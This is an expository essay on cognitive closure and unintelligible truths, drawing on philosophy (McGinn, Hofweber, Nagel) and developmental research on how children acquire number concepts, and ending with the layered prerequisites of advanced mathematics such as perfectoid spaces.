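# Whether some truths are unintelligible to less capable minds

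## What it means for a truth to be unintelligible to a mind

Philosophers use the terms cognitive closure, ineffability and epistemic boundedness for related versions of the idea that a mind may be unable to understand some part of reality because of the kind of mind it is. Someone who lacks the concepts used in a correct description of the world can read the description and get nothing from it. Small children are in this position with most of mathematics, and they usually get out of it by growing up and going to school. Since the 1970s, Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor, Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn have each suggested that adult humans may be in a similar position with other truths, one that education could not change. Other philosophers think this suggestion is wrong, and some think it makes no sense. The disagreement arises partly because people mean different things when they call a truth unintelligible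 to someone.

In *Nagel on Conceivability*, the philosopher Edward (2009) imagines a child who knows how to play chess and is watching two people play. One of them resigns. The child asks why, and hears that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves. Both players explain how and show it on the board, but the child still cannot follow. Edward also stipulates that the players test the child and find that the child can follow simpler checkmates but will never follow one like this.

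The child understands every word in the explanation and knows what a king, a move and checkmate are, but the explanation is very long. To show that a mate in four is forced, the players must answer every reply the defender could make at each of three successive turns. If the defender has ten legal replies each time, the full explanation has a thousand branches. Edward does not say what the child's mind is missing, and remarks that few people have the psychological knowledge to say. Real children improve at chess, so the child's permanent inability to understand is an assumption of the thought experiment rather than a finding about children. The case does at least show that a person can have every concept in a description and still not understand it.

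### Concept, grasp, understanding

Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, defines concepts as "recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts". They are recombinable in that someone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji, and can put anyone else they can think about in either place. Shea distinguishes a concept from the thinker's *conception*, which is the information the thinker stores about the thing. A person can therefore have a concept of something while understanding very little about it. For example, a man who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles has a bad conception of arthritis. He still has the concept because his thought is about the same disease as his doctor's, which is why he counts as wrong about it.

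Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views, on which concepts are mental representations, abilities, or abstract meanings. The question of unintelligible truths mostly doesn't depend on which view is right, but the choice may affect whether it makes sense to talk about concepts humans can't acquire. Christopher Peacocke, who favours abstract meanings, thinks there could be concepts that human beings will never acquire because of their intellectual limits, and he objects that this would make no sense if concepts were mental representations. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence reply that a *type* of mental representation can have no instance in anyone's mind. If they are right, people who hold either view can talk about concepts beyond human reach, though this doesn't settle whether any exist.

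Grasping something takes more than believing it. *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (Bourget, 2015) describes cases in which someone believes a claim without grasping it. In one, you have read every line of a proof and know on good authority that the conclusion follows, but you do not see how. After several more readings you do see how, though you have gained no new belief about the proof. In another, a student believes that the volume of the Sun is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres and can calculate with the figure, but Bourget suggests that nothing running through the student's mind would be different if the exponent were 19.

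Understanding usually means grasping how things connect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Alison Hills calls this sort of ability "cognitive control", which means being able to draw new conclusions from a connection rather than merely assent to it. Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan question whether this is special to understanding, since ordinary knowledge takes abilities too. Bourget also objects, arguing that conscious experience explains grasping better than skill at inference does.

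Bourget's standard is high. If nobody really grasps the volume of the Sun, then astronomers routinely work with truths they don't grasp, and this causes them few problems. A lower standard suits the question about limits better. By this standard, a truth is intelligible to a mind that can grasp what the description says and reason with it, beyond repeating it or applying it by rote. The child in the chess example can repeat "mate in four" and can even apply it, by concluding that the loser was right to resign, but can't tell whether the mate would still work if one pawn were a square further on.

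### Five ways to miss a truth

A true description can fail to get through to someone for at least five different reasons.

1. Nobody has told them. A woman is waiting for a friend and does not know that he is stuck in traffic.
2. They lack a concept that they could learn. Edward's example is a person who has never seen snow, and who may be unable to think that snow is falling until somebody shows them some and teaches them to think of it that way.
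3. They can get the concept only by borrowing it. Nobody alive has met Socrates, and people can think about him only because others passed the name down.
4. They have all the concepts, but the combination is too long or too intricate to hold together. This is the chess child's trouble, or seems to be.
5. Minds of their kind cannot form the concept at all, whatever anyone teaches them.

A mind that lacks a teachable concept can acquire it through developmental preparation, which is the growth, teaching or experience that gives the mind what it needs to understand a description. Learning what snow is takes an afternoon, while learning mathematics takes years, partly because many mathematical concepts have conceptual prerequisites, other concepts that the learner must have first. Edward notes that small children often lack the mathematical concepts and are not yet at a stage where anyone could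 teach them.

When Nagel and McGinn write about human limits, they mean the last item on the list or something close to it. Nagel compares these limits to those of people whose mental age stays at nine for life. All five failures can feel the same to the mind that has them, either like blank incomprehension or like nothing at all, so it helps to have a way to tell them apart that does not depend on how they feel.

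### Ineffable, unknowable, incomprehensible

In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, Hofweber calls a truth *ineffable* for us if we can neither think it nor say it. He distinguishes this from being unknowable or incomprehensible. Nobody will ever know whether the number of grains of sand on Earth on February 18, 1923, was odd or even, but anyone can think that it was odd. Perhaps nobody can comprehend why there is anything at all, but the fact that there is something is easy to state. If knowing a truth requires at least representing it, as is usually assumed, then all ineffable truths are unknowable, but not vice versa.

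By these definitions, nothing in the chess example is ineffable to the child, who can think and say that there was a forced mate in four. Unintelligibility is therefore broader than ineffability, since it includes all truths that a mind cannot represent and some that it can.

Hofweber then distinguishes two kinds of ineffable truth. A truth is *de facto* ineffable if only a lack of time and memory prevents us from thinking or saying it. An example is the exact distance at this moment between every grain of sand on Earth and every other. About 10²⁴ grains make about 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs, and a person who read out one distance per second would need roughly 10³⁰ times the present age of the universe. No human being will ever think that whole fact, but each part of it is trivial (this grain is so many metres from that one), and the whole is just the parts strung together. A *completely* ineffable truth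 would be one that we could not think or say even with unlimited time and memory. Hofweber reserves the serious question for truths of this second kind.

### The incommunicability test

Hofweber proposes an incommunicability test to clarify what "in principle" means here. Suppose another creature can represent a truth, has mastered our language, and generally converses well with us. If it still could not convey that truth to us, however hard it tried, the truth is beyond us in principle. If it could, whatever was stopping us was not a limit in principle.

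The single word "traffic" can explain why a friend is late. Philosophers disagree about whether telling someone something can pass on understanding as easily as it passes on a fact such as a train time. Myles Burnyeat thought it could not, and teachers will see his point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that "traffic" immediately gives understanding to a hearer who already has the right concepts.

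Explaining snow takes more than a word, but the test allows any amount of help, including lessons, so a concept that can be taught counts as communicable. Small children are a harder case. Even an endlessly patient tutor could not teach calculus to a three-year-old this year, but could probably do it over fifteen years. Hofweber holds fixed what he calls "our basic cognitive setup" and lets other things vary, such as where in the universe we are. It is not obvious whether growing up changes a child's setup or only adds content to it. On Edward's interpretation of Nagel, anything a person could conceive only after a dramatic improvement in their mental faculties does not count as possible for minds like theirs. This leaves unclear how large an improvement must be to count as "dramatic", and the answer for real children depends on how they acquire concepts.

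Borrowed concepts cause a different problem, because they make the test too easy to pass. Suppose we cannot think about some object because it is too far away for any signal from it to reach us. An alien who can refer to it could tell us its name, and we could then talk about it much as we talk about Socrates. Perhaps the alien could also lend us a predicate, such as Hofweber's invented "wallereanesfsa". He allows that this might be enough for us to represent the property without understanding it. The alien could even give a name, say "Fred", to an entire truth that we cannot think, and we could then say that Fred is true. Hofweber considers this too shallow a way to represent a truth, so he lets us borrow names for ordinary objects but not for facts or propositions.

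That repair suits his question, which is about representation, but it is too lenient for intelligibility. A person might correctly say that something is wallereanesfsa but be able to conclude nothing from it except that the aliens say so. That person would be saying something true without understanding it. The creature in the test has to enable us to reason with the words ourselves, not just supply them.

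A truth may also contain too much material for a mind to take in. In the case of the grains of sand, the creature could read us the list if we had enough time and memory. The chess child is a harder case, because someone has already tried to explain the truth to the child and failed. If the child's trouble is a small working memory, more memory would cure it, and the limit is of the same sort as with the sand. If more memory would not cure it, the child can never understand the truth, despite already having every concept in it. Edward leaves both possibilities open. The second has no place in Hofweber's scheme, which sorts truths by whether we can represent them. It also means that someone can argue for human limits without arguing that we lack any concept.

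There are also concepts that a kind of mind can never form. Under the test, truths that need these concepts are unintelligible to it by definition, because no help would be enough. Hofweber doubts that the missing concept would be of an object or even a property, and looks instead to the structure of thoughts. Many human thoughts attribute a property to an object, but "the pipe burst because the water froze" joins two whole thoughts with "because", and no object or property is an obvious substitute for that word. Humans happen to have "because", but they may lack other structures of this kind that are needed to describe reality. A truth that needed a missing structure would be *structurally* ineffable, and borrowing a name from the alien would not help.

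As Hofweber admits, nobody can give an example of a truth that humans can't understand, because stating it would show that we can. The test clarifies what it means to claim that human minds are limited, but nobody could apply it to humans and be sure of the result, because a creature that failed to explain something to us might just be a poor teacher.

### Two kinds of closure

McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) introduced the best-known term for a limit of this last kind, *cognitive closure*. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property P, or to a theory T, when its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp of P (or an understanding of T)". Closure is relative to the kind of mind. McGinn presumes that monkeys are closed to the property of being an electron, even though that property is real. He used the notion to argue that human beings are closed to whatever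 explains how brains produce consciousness.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, object that the brackets in McGinn's definition make two different predicaments look like one. A mind may be unable to form a representation of a property, or it may have the representation but be unable to make sense of it. Hofweber also finds it unclear which of these McGinn means. Boudry and colleagues distinguish *representational closure*, which is being unable to form any correct theory of some part of reality, from *imaginative closure*, which is having the correct theory but being unable to grasp it intuitively.

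Their illustration is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of the cube. It seems that nobody can picture one, but its parts are easy to count. An ordinary cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. Sliding it by the length of one edge, in a fourth direction at right angles to the other three, traces out a tesseract. The cube's starting and finishing positions together have 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces. Each of the 8 moving corners traces out another edge, making 32 edges, and each of the 12 moving edges sweeps out another face, making 24 faces. A reader who follows this count has derived facts about an object they cannot visualise. Mathematicians can work out much more, including its symmetries and the shadows it casts in three dimensions.

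Humans are therefore not representationally closed to the tesseract, but they may well be imaginatively closed to it. Bourget says that we cannot fully grasp it even if we can reason about it by analogy with cubes. But a geometer who can answer new questions about tesseracts and explain the answers meets the lower standard of reasoning with the description, and it would be odd to put that geometer in the same class as the chess child. Boudry and colleagues do not define imaginative closure exactly. Their other example is curved space-time, which physicists cannot picture the way they picture a falling apple but can describe well enough to make satellite navigation work. If closure is only this, humans already live with it. It would be a much greater loss if no human could ever write down a correct theory of some part of reality, and evidence that people find a subject bewildering is not yet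 evidence that no human could write one.

### Truths that need an experience

Some truths seem to require a particular kind of experience to understand. Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat, an animal that finds its way by echoes, and Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has never seen red. McGinn counts such cases as cognitive closure because he holds that a mind can form concepts only of the kinds of experience it has itself. For Bourget, Mary may already know that ripe tomatoes are red, but she gains a grasp of this fact when she leaves the room. He cites Knut Nordby, who saw no colours and wrote of his thorough knowledge of colour science that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". *Why Mary left her room* (2023) also treats this kind of grasping as distinct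 from propositional knowledge. Hofweber leaves thoughts of this type out of his inquiry because the puzzle they raise is whether people can think things that they cannot put into words. These cases also differ from those of the chess child and the missing concept because Mary lacks an experience, not intelligence or study. The bat has the experience that Nagel lacks, even though it could not understand any of this discussion.

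## How children come to grasp concepts they lacked

Much of what psychologists know about how children acquire new concepts comes from research on number words. An experimenter can easily check what a child means by "four", but a child who fails the check may lack the concept of four, or may have it and lack information or practice. If children only ever lacked information or practice, their situation would have little bearing on minds that lack concepts.

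Researchers usually test whether a child understands number words with the Give-N task ("give a number"), in which an experimenter asks the child for one toy from a pile, then for two, three and so on. Karen Wynn gave the task its modern form in two papers, from 1990 and 1992. According to Condry (2008), most of the two-and-a-half-year-olds Wynn tested handed over a single object when she asked for one. When she asked for two or three, most handed over a handful whose size was unrelated to the number word, even though they had just used those words in counting. Wynn called such children "grabbers". In *Thirty Years of the Give-N Task*, Wege, Bourque and colleagues (2025) write that a grabber who is asked how many toys there are may count "one, two, three, four, five", hear that the experimenter wanted four, and often be unable to correct the number.

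Children get out of this state one number at a time. For some months a child is a "one-knower", who can reliably give one toy but no other number. The child then becomes a two-knower, a three-knower and sometimes a four-knower. After that the child seems to realise that counting can produce a set of any size, and can give as many toys as they can count. Researchers call children at this stage cardinal-principle knowers, after the principle that the last number counted is the size of the set.

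Le Corre and Carey (2007), in *One, two, three, four, nothing more*, tested 116 English-speaking children in the Boston area. The experimenter asked each child for a number of toys, then for one more after a correct response or one fewer after a wrong one. To count as knowing "three", a child had to give three toys on at least two-thirds of the requests for three, and no more than half as often when asked for a different number.

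| Level in Le Corre and Carey's sample | Children | Mean age | Age range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-knowers | 6 | 3 years 9 months | 3 years 0 months to 4 years 4 months |
| Two-knowers | 14 | 3 years 8 months | 3 years 2 months to 4 years 4 months |
| Three-knowers | 18 | 3 years 7 months | 3 years 0 months to 4 years 0 months |
| Four-knowers | 7 | 3 years 6 months | 3 years 0 months to 4 years 0 months |
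| Cardinal-principle knowers | 71 | 4 years 4 months | 3 years 2 months to 5 years 7 months |

The one-knowers were slightly older on average than the four-knowers, but only because the sample included no children under three, so any one-knowers in it were late ones. Middle-class children learning English usually reach the cardinal principle between three and a half and four and a half. The age ranges are more informative than the means. All five ranges include three and a half, so age alone does not determine what a child understands about number.

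The stages may be less tidy than the table suggests. Wege and colleagues reviewed 210 articles reporting on more than 15,000 children, and 109 of the articles sorted children into these levels. About two-thirds of those 109 used the up-and-down procedure, which relies on the assumption that children learn the small numbers in order and rarely tests anything above six. Researchers also disagreed about how many toys a child must be able to give to be credited with the cardinal principle, with cut-offs ranging from four to ten. Some have found children who can give five but not six or seven, which is hard to explain if one insight covers every number. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* collects further evidence that children partly know the next number above their level. The sudden leap at the end is therefore doubtful. Still, many children can recite the number words up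 to ten for a year or more before they can use most of them.

### Missing concepts or missing practice

Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel argued in 1978 that children have the principles of counting in a non-verbal form before they learn any number words. On their view, a toddler who fails the Give-N task has the concept but struggles with the task. The task is fairly demanding because the child must remember the target number, count and stop in time. In *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (2005), Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues therefore also gave two-, three- and four-year-olds easier tasks, such as watching a puppet count and judging the result. With a few exceptions, the children who failed the hard tasks also failed the easy ones.

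In *How Counting Represents Number*, Sarnecka and Carey (2008) used the Give-N task to sort 73 children aged two to four, then tested whether they knew how adding an object changes the number word. For example, a child would hear that a box held five things, see one more go in, and have to choose between "six" and "seven". Only the children who could give every number requested did well on such questions. The others counted competently, and a high percentage of them knew that the last word of a count answers "how many?", but they could not reason with the counting procedure.

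Even the children who pass still have more to learn. In 2017, Pierina Cheung, Miriam Rubenson and David Barner tested 100 children aged four to seven. They found that children did not apply the "one more" rule to every number they could count to until about age five and a half or six, roughly two years after most children learn to count out sets.

Young children may lack some understanding of exact numbers, not just the names for them. In five studies, Schneider and colleagues (2022) asked three- to five-year-olds to match one set of objects to another. How exactly the children matched the sets depended partly on whether they understood how counting represents number, and not only on whether they knew a few number words. This is a correlation, but it is hard to explain if the children lacked only vocabulary.

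Failing a task is weaker evidence about a child's concepts than succeeding at it. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) gives the example of an error that infants make between about seven and twelve months. After finding a toy several times in one place, they keep reaching there even when they have watched someone hide it in another. They do this partly because they cannot yet control their actions well, so the error doesn't show that they lack the concept of an object that still exists when hidden. The evidence that children at first lack a number concept is stronger because tasks with quite different demands give similar results.

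### Building a number concept

In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (2004), Carey argues that children get the missing concept through *bootstrapping*, a process in which they build a concept that their earlier concepts could not express. On her account, infants start with some unlearned concepts, including two ways of representing quantity, neither of which can represent exactly seven. One is approximate and depends on ratios, so 5 and 10 are easier to tell apart than 45 and 50. The other keeps a separate mental symbol for each object in view, but only up to about three objects in infants and four in adults.

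Carey's steps from there to "seven" are roughly these:

1. The child memorises "one, two, three, four, five" as a string of sounds. The words have an order but no numerical meaning yet.
2. The child stores mental models of very small sets: a single individual, a pair, a trio. Grammar probably helps, since "a dog" and "dogs" already mark a difference of this sort.
3. The child links the first few words to these models. To decide whether "two" fits the dogs in the yard, the child makes a temporary model of the dogs, pairs it off against the stored models, and picks the word that goes with the match.
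4. The child notices that one step along the list, from "two" to "three", goes with one more individual in the set.
5. The child generalises: for any word on the list, the next word names a set with one more. "Seven" now means one more than six.

The spoken list is essential here because it gives "seven" a place in a sequence before the child has any idea what the word means. Carey thinks this kind of learning requires external symbols. Since babies have none, she infers that they could not have learned their first concepts this way.

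Le Corre and Carey tested whether the approximate system also contributes. They showed children cards with up to ten dots for about a second each and asked them to guess the number. Of the 71 cardinal-principle knowers, 30 on the whole gave no larger guesses for ten dots than for six, although they could count out six toys. Their mean age was 4 years 1 month, compared with 4 years 6 months for the 41 whose guesses did rise. Children therefore seem to connect the larger number words with approximate sizes only some months after they grasp the cardinal principle, so they probably don't derive the principle from that connection. However, the delay is inferred from comparing two groups of different ages, because the study didn't follow the same children over time.

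Other psychologists reject parts of this account. Gelman and Cordes argue that counting principles are specific to number rather than built from non-numerical parts. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, denies that counting is central to number concepts and thinks children combine their early representations through language more generally.

### Numbers with no next number

Children learn that every number has a next one, then later meet fractions, which don't. No fraction comes right after 1/2. For example, 5/8 is halfway between 1/2 and 3/4, 9/16 is halfway between 1/2 and 5/8, and so on without end. A child who thinks the counting numbers are the only numbers cannot make sense of this by learning one more fact about counting numbers.

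For *Never Getting to Zero* (2005), Carol Smith, Gregg Solomon and Susan Carey interviewed American pupils in the third to sixth grades, aged roughly eight to twelve. They asked whether there are any numbers between 0 and 1, whether repeatedly halving a number would ever produce zero, what the two parts of a fraction mean, and which of two fractions is larger. They also asked whether repeatedly halving a piece of matter would ever leave nothing. The answers were strongly correlated. Pupils who mentioned numbers between 0 and 1 without prompting tended to say that halving never reaches zero, to understand a fraction as a division, to compare fractions correctly, and to think of matter as endlessly divisible too.

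If the other pupils had only lacked separate facts, one would expect more of them to know some and not others. But a pupil may have answered every question correctly because they are good at mathematics, and the interviews cannot show which insight came first. The education research organisation TERC found in its own work that, of the few pupils who understood that numbers can be divided forever, some talked about "cutting" and compared it to dividing physical stuff. This resembles bootstrapping, because the pupils used the structure of one subject to make sense of another. The comparison with physical stuff eventually fails, since real matter cannot be divided forever.

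Older students have trouble with this too. Vamvakoussi, Christou and Van Dooren (2010) asked Greek and Flemish students how many numbers lie in an interval. The Flemish students did better, but students in both countries passed through very similar intermediate levels, at which their answers depended on whether the endpoints were whole numbers, decimals or fractions. Differences in schooling may explain why the Flemish students had progressed further, but they do not seem to have changed the intermediate levels much.

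### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new concept

Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 and 1980 that learning can never give anyone a concept more expressive than the ones they already have. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Carey (2014) quotes the philosopher Georges Rey's version of the argument, which goes roughly as follows. All learning consists of forming and confirming hypotheses. Learners can state a hypothesis about a new concept only by logically combining concepts they already have. But most concepts expressed by a simple word, such as "dog", are not logical combinations of other concepts. To learn the concept *dog*, then, a learner would have to test a hypothesis that already contained it.

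The argument is easiest to appreciate with a number. Suppose a child is to learn that "seven" applies to sets of seven. To consider that hypothesis, the child has to be able to think of sets of seven. If the child can do so by combining other concepts, those concepts already had the power to express seven, and learning has added a word or a shortcut. If the child cannot, there is no hypothesis to test. Fodor concluded that nearly all the concepts behind simple words are innate. (His separate argument that every mind is bounded does not depend on how children learn.)

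Carey denies that all learning is hypothesis testing. People memorise telephone numbers by rote, and an animal that becomes sick once after eating a new food will avoid that food afterwards, without comparing theories about what made it sick. These examples show that Fodor's description of learning is too narrow, but not that anyone acquires a *concept* this way, because a food aversion isn't obviously a concept of anything. For that, Carey relies on cases like number, in which children first learn a word as part of a list and learn its meaning later, without defining it in terms of older concepts. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with her that people can learn new basic concepts, and add that bootstrapping is only one of the ways.

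Rey replies that possessing a concept is different from being able to use it now. In his sense, someone possesses a concept if some course of development would eventually let them think with it, so a baby possesses *quark*. On his view, bootstrapping may help someone start using a concept, but it doesn't give them a new one. Carey answers that in this sense everyone trivially possesses from birth every concept they will ever use, and that the interesting question is how those concepts become usable.

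The dispute over the word "possess" matters less for the question of human limits. Carey and Rey agree that a three-year-old cannot think about exactly seven things and that the same child can do so later. Any truths beyond humans in principle would require concepts that humans do not possess even in Rey's generous sense. If Carey's account of number succeeds, it shows that the concepts a person can use today are a poor guide to those they could ever use, but not that bootstrapping can reach every concept.

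### Jan and Fran

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield object in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap* (2006) that bootstrapping presupposes what it is supposed to explain. They imagine three-year-old twins, Jan and Fran, who can recite the number words up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both make the inference in Carey's last step, that the next word means one more. Fran goes on to learn ordinary English counting, but Jan's "diabolic parent" teaches her that "none" comes after "nine" and that the list then starts again. Jan says "none" for ten cookies and "one" for eleven or twenty-one.

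Jan is using the remainder after division by ten. She follows the rule as strictly as Fran does, because she moves to the next word whenever a pile grows by one cookie. But her system has only ten numbers, arranged in a circle, while the natural numbers continue forever without repeating. So the rule alone cannot have given Fran the concept of natural number. She also needed to know how the list continues, and a list that continues properly already has the structure of the natural numbers.

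Rips and colleagues deny that this is just the ordinary problem of induction, in which any finite set of examples fits many rules. In that problem, a learner must choose between several hypotheses they already have, but Jan and Fran had not heard of either way of continuing the list when they made their inference.

In *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations* (2008), Carey concedes that simple counting represents only a finite part of the natural numbers, and that children need further resources to reach the whole sequence. This seems right, and it fits Cheung, Rubenson and Barner's finding that children can count out sets about two years before they know that every number has a successor. That leaves a more modest claim, that bootstrapping gives a child exact meanings for a short list of number words.

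Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, tried to answer the objection with a computer model. The model scores possible meanings for number words by how simple they are and how well they fit examples of the words in use. It arrives at the normal counting system even though its possible meanings include circular ones like Jan's. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield replied in 2013 that the model starts with a selected set of basic operations and learns by recombining them, so it illustrates Fodor's view better than Carey's, because the finished concept was expressible from the beginning. I think most readers would agree that they are right, even if the model removes the worry that circular systems make the learning problem hopeless.

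Pantsar (2021) suggests in *Bootstrapping of integer concepts* that the approximate number system and the counting practices of the surrounding culture help keep children from misinterpreting number words. A child with a rough sense that later words go with bigger sets would find it odd to call eleven cookies "one". Le Corre and Carey found that many children who had just grasped the cardinal principle had not yet linked larger number words to larger sets, which limits this suggestion. The approximate system could still rule out Jan's circle later, when children learn how the list continues past ten.

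### Readiness

Jean Piaget, Lev Vygotsky and Jerome Bruner disagreed about when a child is ready to learn something. Piaget thought that children's reasoning develops through stages in a fixed order, and that children taught something beyond their stage learn to say the right words without understanding them. His best-known evidence comes from conservation tasks. An experimenter pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one and asks whether the amount has changed. Children younger than about six or seven usually say there is now more.

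Vygotsky emphasized what children can do with help. His *zone of proximal development* is the gap between the problems a child can solve alone and those they can solve with guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. He thought teaching within this zone brings about development and need not wait for it. Bruner went further in *The Process of Education* (1960), proposing that teachers can teach any subject in some intellectually honest form to any child at any stage of development. He wanted schools to return to the same ideas repeatedly, in a more advanced form each time.

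Bruner's claim depends heavily on what counts as an honest form of a subject. A six-year-old can learn that a rolling ball speeds up, and speed is part of what calculus studies. But the child could not use this to work out how far the ball has gone. So Bruner could be right that any subject can be taught to a young child in some honest form, even if many truths within each subject remain unintelligible to the child for years.

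In 1969, Rochel Gelman tested Piaget's view directly by training five-year-olds who had failed conservation tasks for length, number, mass and liquid. In training, a child saw three items at a time, for example three rows of counters, and had to pick two with the same number or two with different numbers. Misleading cues, such as the spacing of the counters, kept changing, and the experimenter told the child after each choice whether it was right. Afterwards the children were nearly perfect at conserving length and number. They also answered correctly on about 60 per cent of the tests of mass and liquid, which the training had not covered, and the improvement was still there two to three weeks later.

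That is a large effect for children whom a strict stage theory would consider unready. But Gelman thought the children had been attending to the wrong features. If so, her training did not give them a missing concept, and some apparent gaps in children's concepts are gaps in attention. A defender of Piaget can also argue that five-year-olds are already close to the next stage.

Bearison (1969), in *Role of measurement operations in the acquisition of conservation*, trained 17 non-conserving kindergarten children by having them count and compare separate units of liquid. Their conservation of continuous quantities improved, with some transfer to other tasks. The training used a concept the children already had, number, to help them with one they were struggling with.

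The success of such training seems to depend on what the child already understands. In Geneva, Piaget's collaborators Bärbel Inhelder and Hermine Sinclair found that the lower a child's initial level, the more the new learning stayed confined to the problem taught. Yi Ting Huang, Elizabeth Spelke and Jesse Snedeker found a similar pattern with number words in 2010. After lessons on "four", children who already knew the words up to "three" could apply the new word, at least approximately, to new kinds of object. After comparable lessons on "three", children who knew only "one" and "two" could pick out three dogs but did not extend the word to three cows.

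These results fit Vygotsky's idea fairly well, and so does some of the recent work on the Give-N task. Wege and colleagues report that children reach lower levels when the experimenter doesn't ask follow-up questions such as "can you count and make sure?" A child who fails alone but succeeds after a prompt is in Vygotsky's zone by definition. Some researchers have found that children have partial knowledge of the next number, which may make the next lesson useful. However, Vygotsky's idea doesn't predict how wide the zone is, so one can always explain a failed lesson by saying that it fell outside the zone.

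### Brain growth and teaching

The previous results do not show whether children need teaching, a more mature brain, or both. Children grow older while they learn, so separating the two factors requires a special comparison.

One way to separate the effect of language from that of brain growth is to compare children of similar ages who hear different language. Some dialects of Slovenian have a dual, a grammatical form for exactly two things, and others lack it. *Does Grammatical Structure Accelerate Number Word Learning* reports that, on the Give-N task, children whose dialect had the dual learned "two" earlier than children whose dialect lacked it. Brain growth is an unlikely explanation, because the children differed mainly in the grammar they heard. Adults in communities without number words have difficulty with exact large numbers despite their mature brains, which is further reason to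 think that brain growth isn't sufficient.

Teaching isn't enough either, at least in the short run. The children in the study by Huang, Spelke and Snedeker received similar lessons but learned different amounts. They may have differed in the concepts they already had, since knowing "three" helps a child learn "four". They may also have differed in memory or attention, which improve as the brain develops. Carey's example of infants reaching to the wrong hiding place shows that immature control can make children fail a task even when they have the concept. To find out which difference mattered, researchers would have to give the same lessons to older beginners who knew no more number words than the younger ones.

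For small numbers, then, preparation clearly includes teaching or something close to it, such as hearing people count, and probably includes some growth. This helps explain why a three-year-old cannot learn calculus this year. The child lacks, among other things, a long series of concepts that a tutor could supply. But the child would also grow during fifteen years of tutoring, and studies of number words cannot show how much that growth would contribute to learning calculus.

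## Why advanced mathematics must be learned in order

A three-year-old must learn a long series of concepts before calculus, and a tutor cannot teach them in just any order. Educated adults face the same constraint with more advanced mathematics. In 2012 the mathematician Peter Scholze introduced objects called perfectoid spaces, and one of his main theorems relates perfectoid spaces in characteristic zero to perfectoid spaces in characteristic p. Most intelligent adults don't know these terms, so they can't understand what the theorem claims, and they probably couldn't follow its proof either.

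### Unfolding one definition

Buzzard, Commelin and Massot (2019), in *Formalising perfectoid spaces*, wrote out the definition of a perfectoid space in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The final definition is only a few lines long, but almost every term in it has a definition of its own. Informally, and following one term at a time, the chain goes like this:

1. A *perfectoid space* is a space in which every point has a neighbourhood of a standard form, built from a perfectoid ring.
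2. A *perfectoid ring* is a Tate ring that meets four further conditions, one of which concerns pth powers for a fixed prime number p.
3. A *Tate ring* is a Huber ring with an element that has a reciprocal and whose powers get closer and closer to zero.
4. A *Huber ring* is a topological ring with an open part in which "close to zero" has a special meaning based on divisibility, much as 1,000 is closer to zero than 10 if one goes by how many times ten divides a number.
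5. A *topological ring* is a system with addition and multiplication, plus a topology that makes both operations continuous.
6. An operation is *continuous* if inputs close enough to a given input always produce outputs as close as one likes to the original output.
7. A *topology* makes "close" precise by specifying which sets of elements count as open, subject to a few rules.

Sets, addition and multiplication are school mathematics, so this strand has seven layers above school level. There are other strands. For example, the "standard form" in the first line depends on sheaves, which attach a ring to each open region of a space. Buzzard and colleagues spent most of their effort on that part of the definition.

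In principle, a reader could replace each term with its definition until only terms taught in school remained. But if every definition mentioned just three other defined terms, seven rounds of replacement would turn one term into 3⁷, or 2,187. Nobody could hold a sentence like that in mind. Mathematicians can understand Huber rings because they have already learned to treat "topological ring" as one concept.

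In *What is the point of computers?*, Buzzard (2021) recalls that the project took eight months and about 16,000 lines of code to get a computer to read the line "let X be a perfectoid space". A computer needs more detail than a person does, though Buzzard allows that a full definition for human readers might also run to several thousand lines. At the end, the team could construct only one example, the empty perfectoid space, which has no points, and the proof that the empty set qualifies is very simple. So a theorem can have an easy proof and still mean nothing to someone who lacks the concepts in its statement.

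### A model of prerequisites

Doignon and Falmagne (2015), in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, describe an exact model of prerequisites that they first proposed in 1985. They divide a subject into *items*, which are types of problem, such as solving a quadratic equation. A *knowledge state* is a set of items that a student could have mastered without having mastered any others. A *learning path* is a sequence of states from knowing nothing to knowing the whole subject. The *outer fringe* of a state is the set of items that a student in that state could learn next.

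Suppose a small course has four items: fractions, functions, limits and derivatives. A student needs both fractions and functions to learn limits, and limits to learn derivatives. The four items have 16 subsets, but only six are possible states of a student's knowledge.

| What the student has mastered | Outer fringe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fractions, functions |
| Fractions | Functions |
| Functions | Fractions |
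| Fractions and functions | Limits |
| Fractions, functions and limits | Derivatives |
| All four | Nothing |

The other ten subsets are impossible because each includes an item without its prerequisites, as "fractions and derivatives" does. A student can start with either fractions or functions, and the two learning paths merge once the student has learned both.

Doignon and Falmagne give a more realistic example with ten items from beginning algebra, which have 1,024 subsets but only 34 states. Some items have alternative prerequisites. A student can learn to graph a line from its equation after learning either to graph functions on the integers or both to multiply binomials and to simplify quotients with exponents. Solving advanced word problems with systems of equations, however, requires mastering all nine other items.

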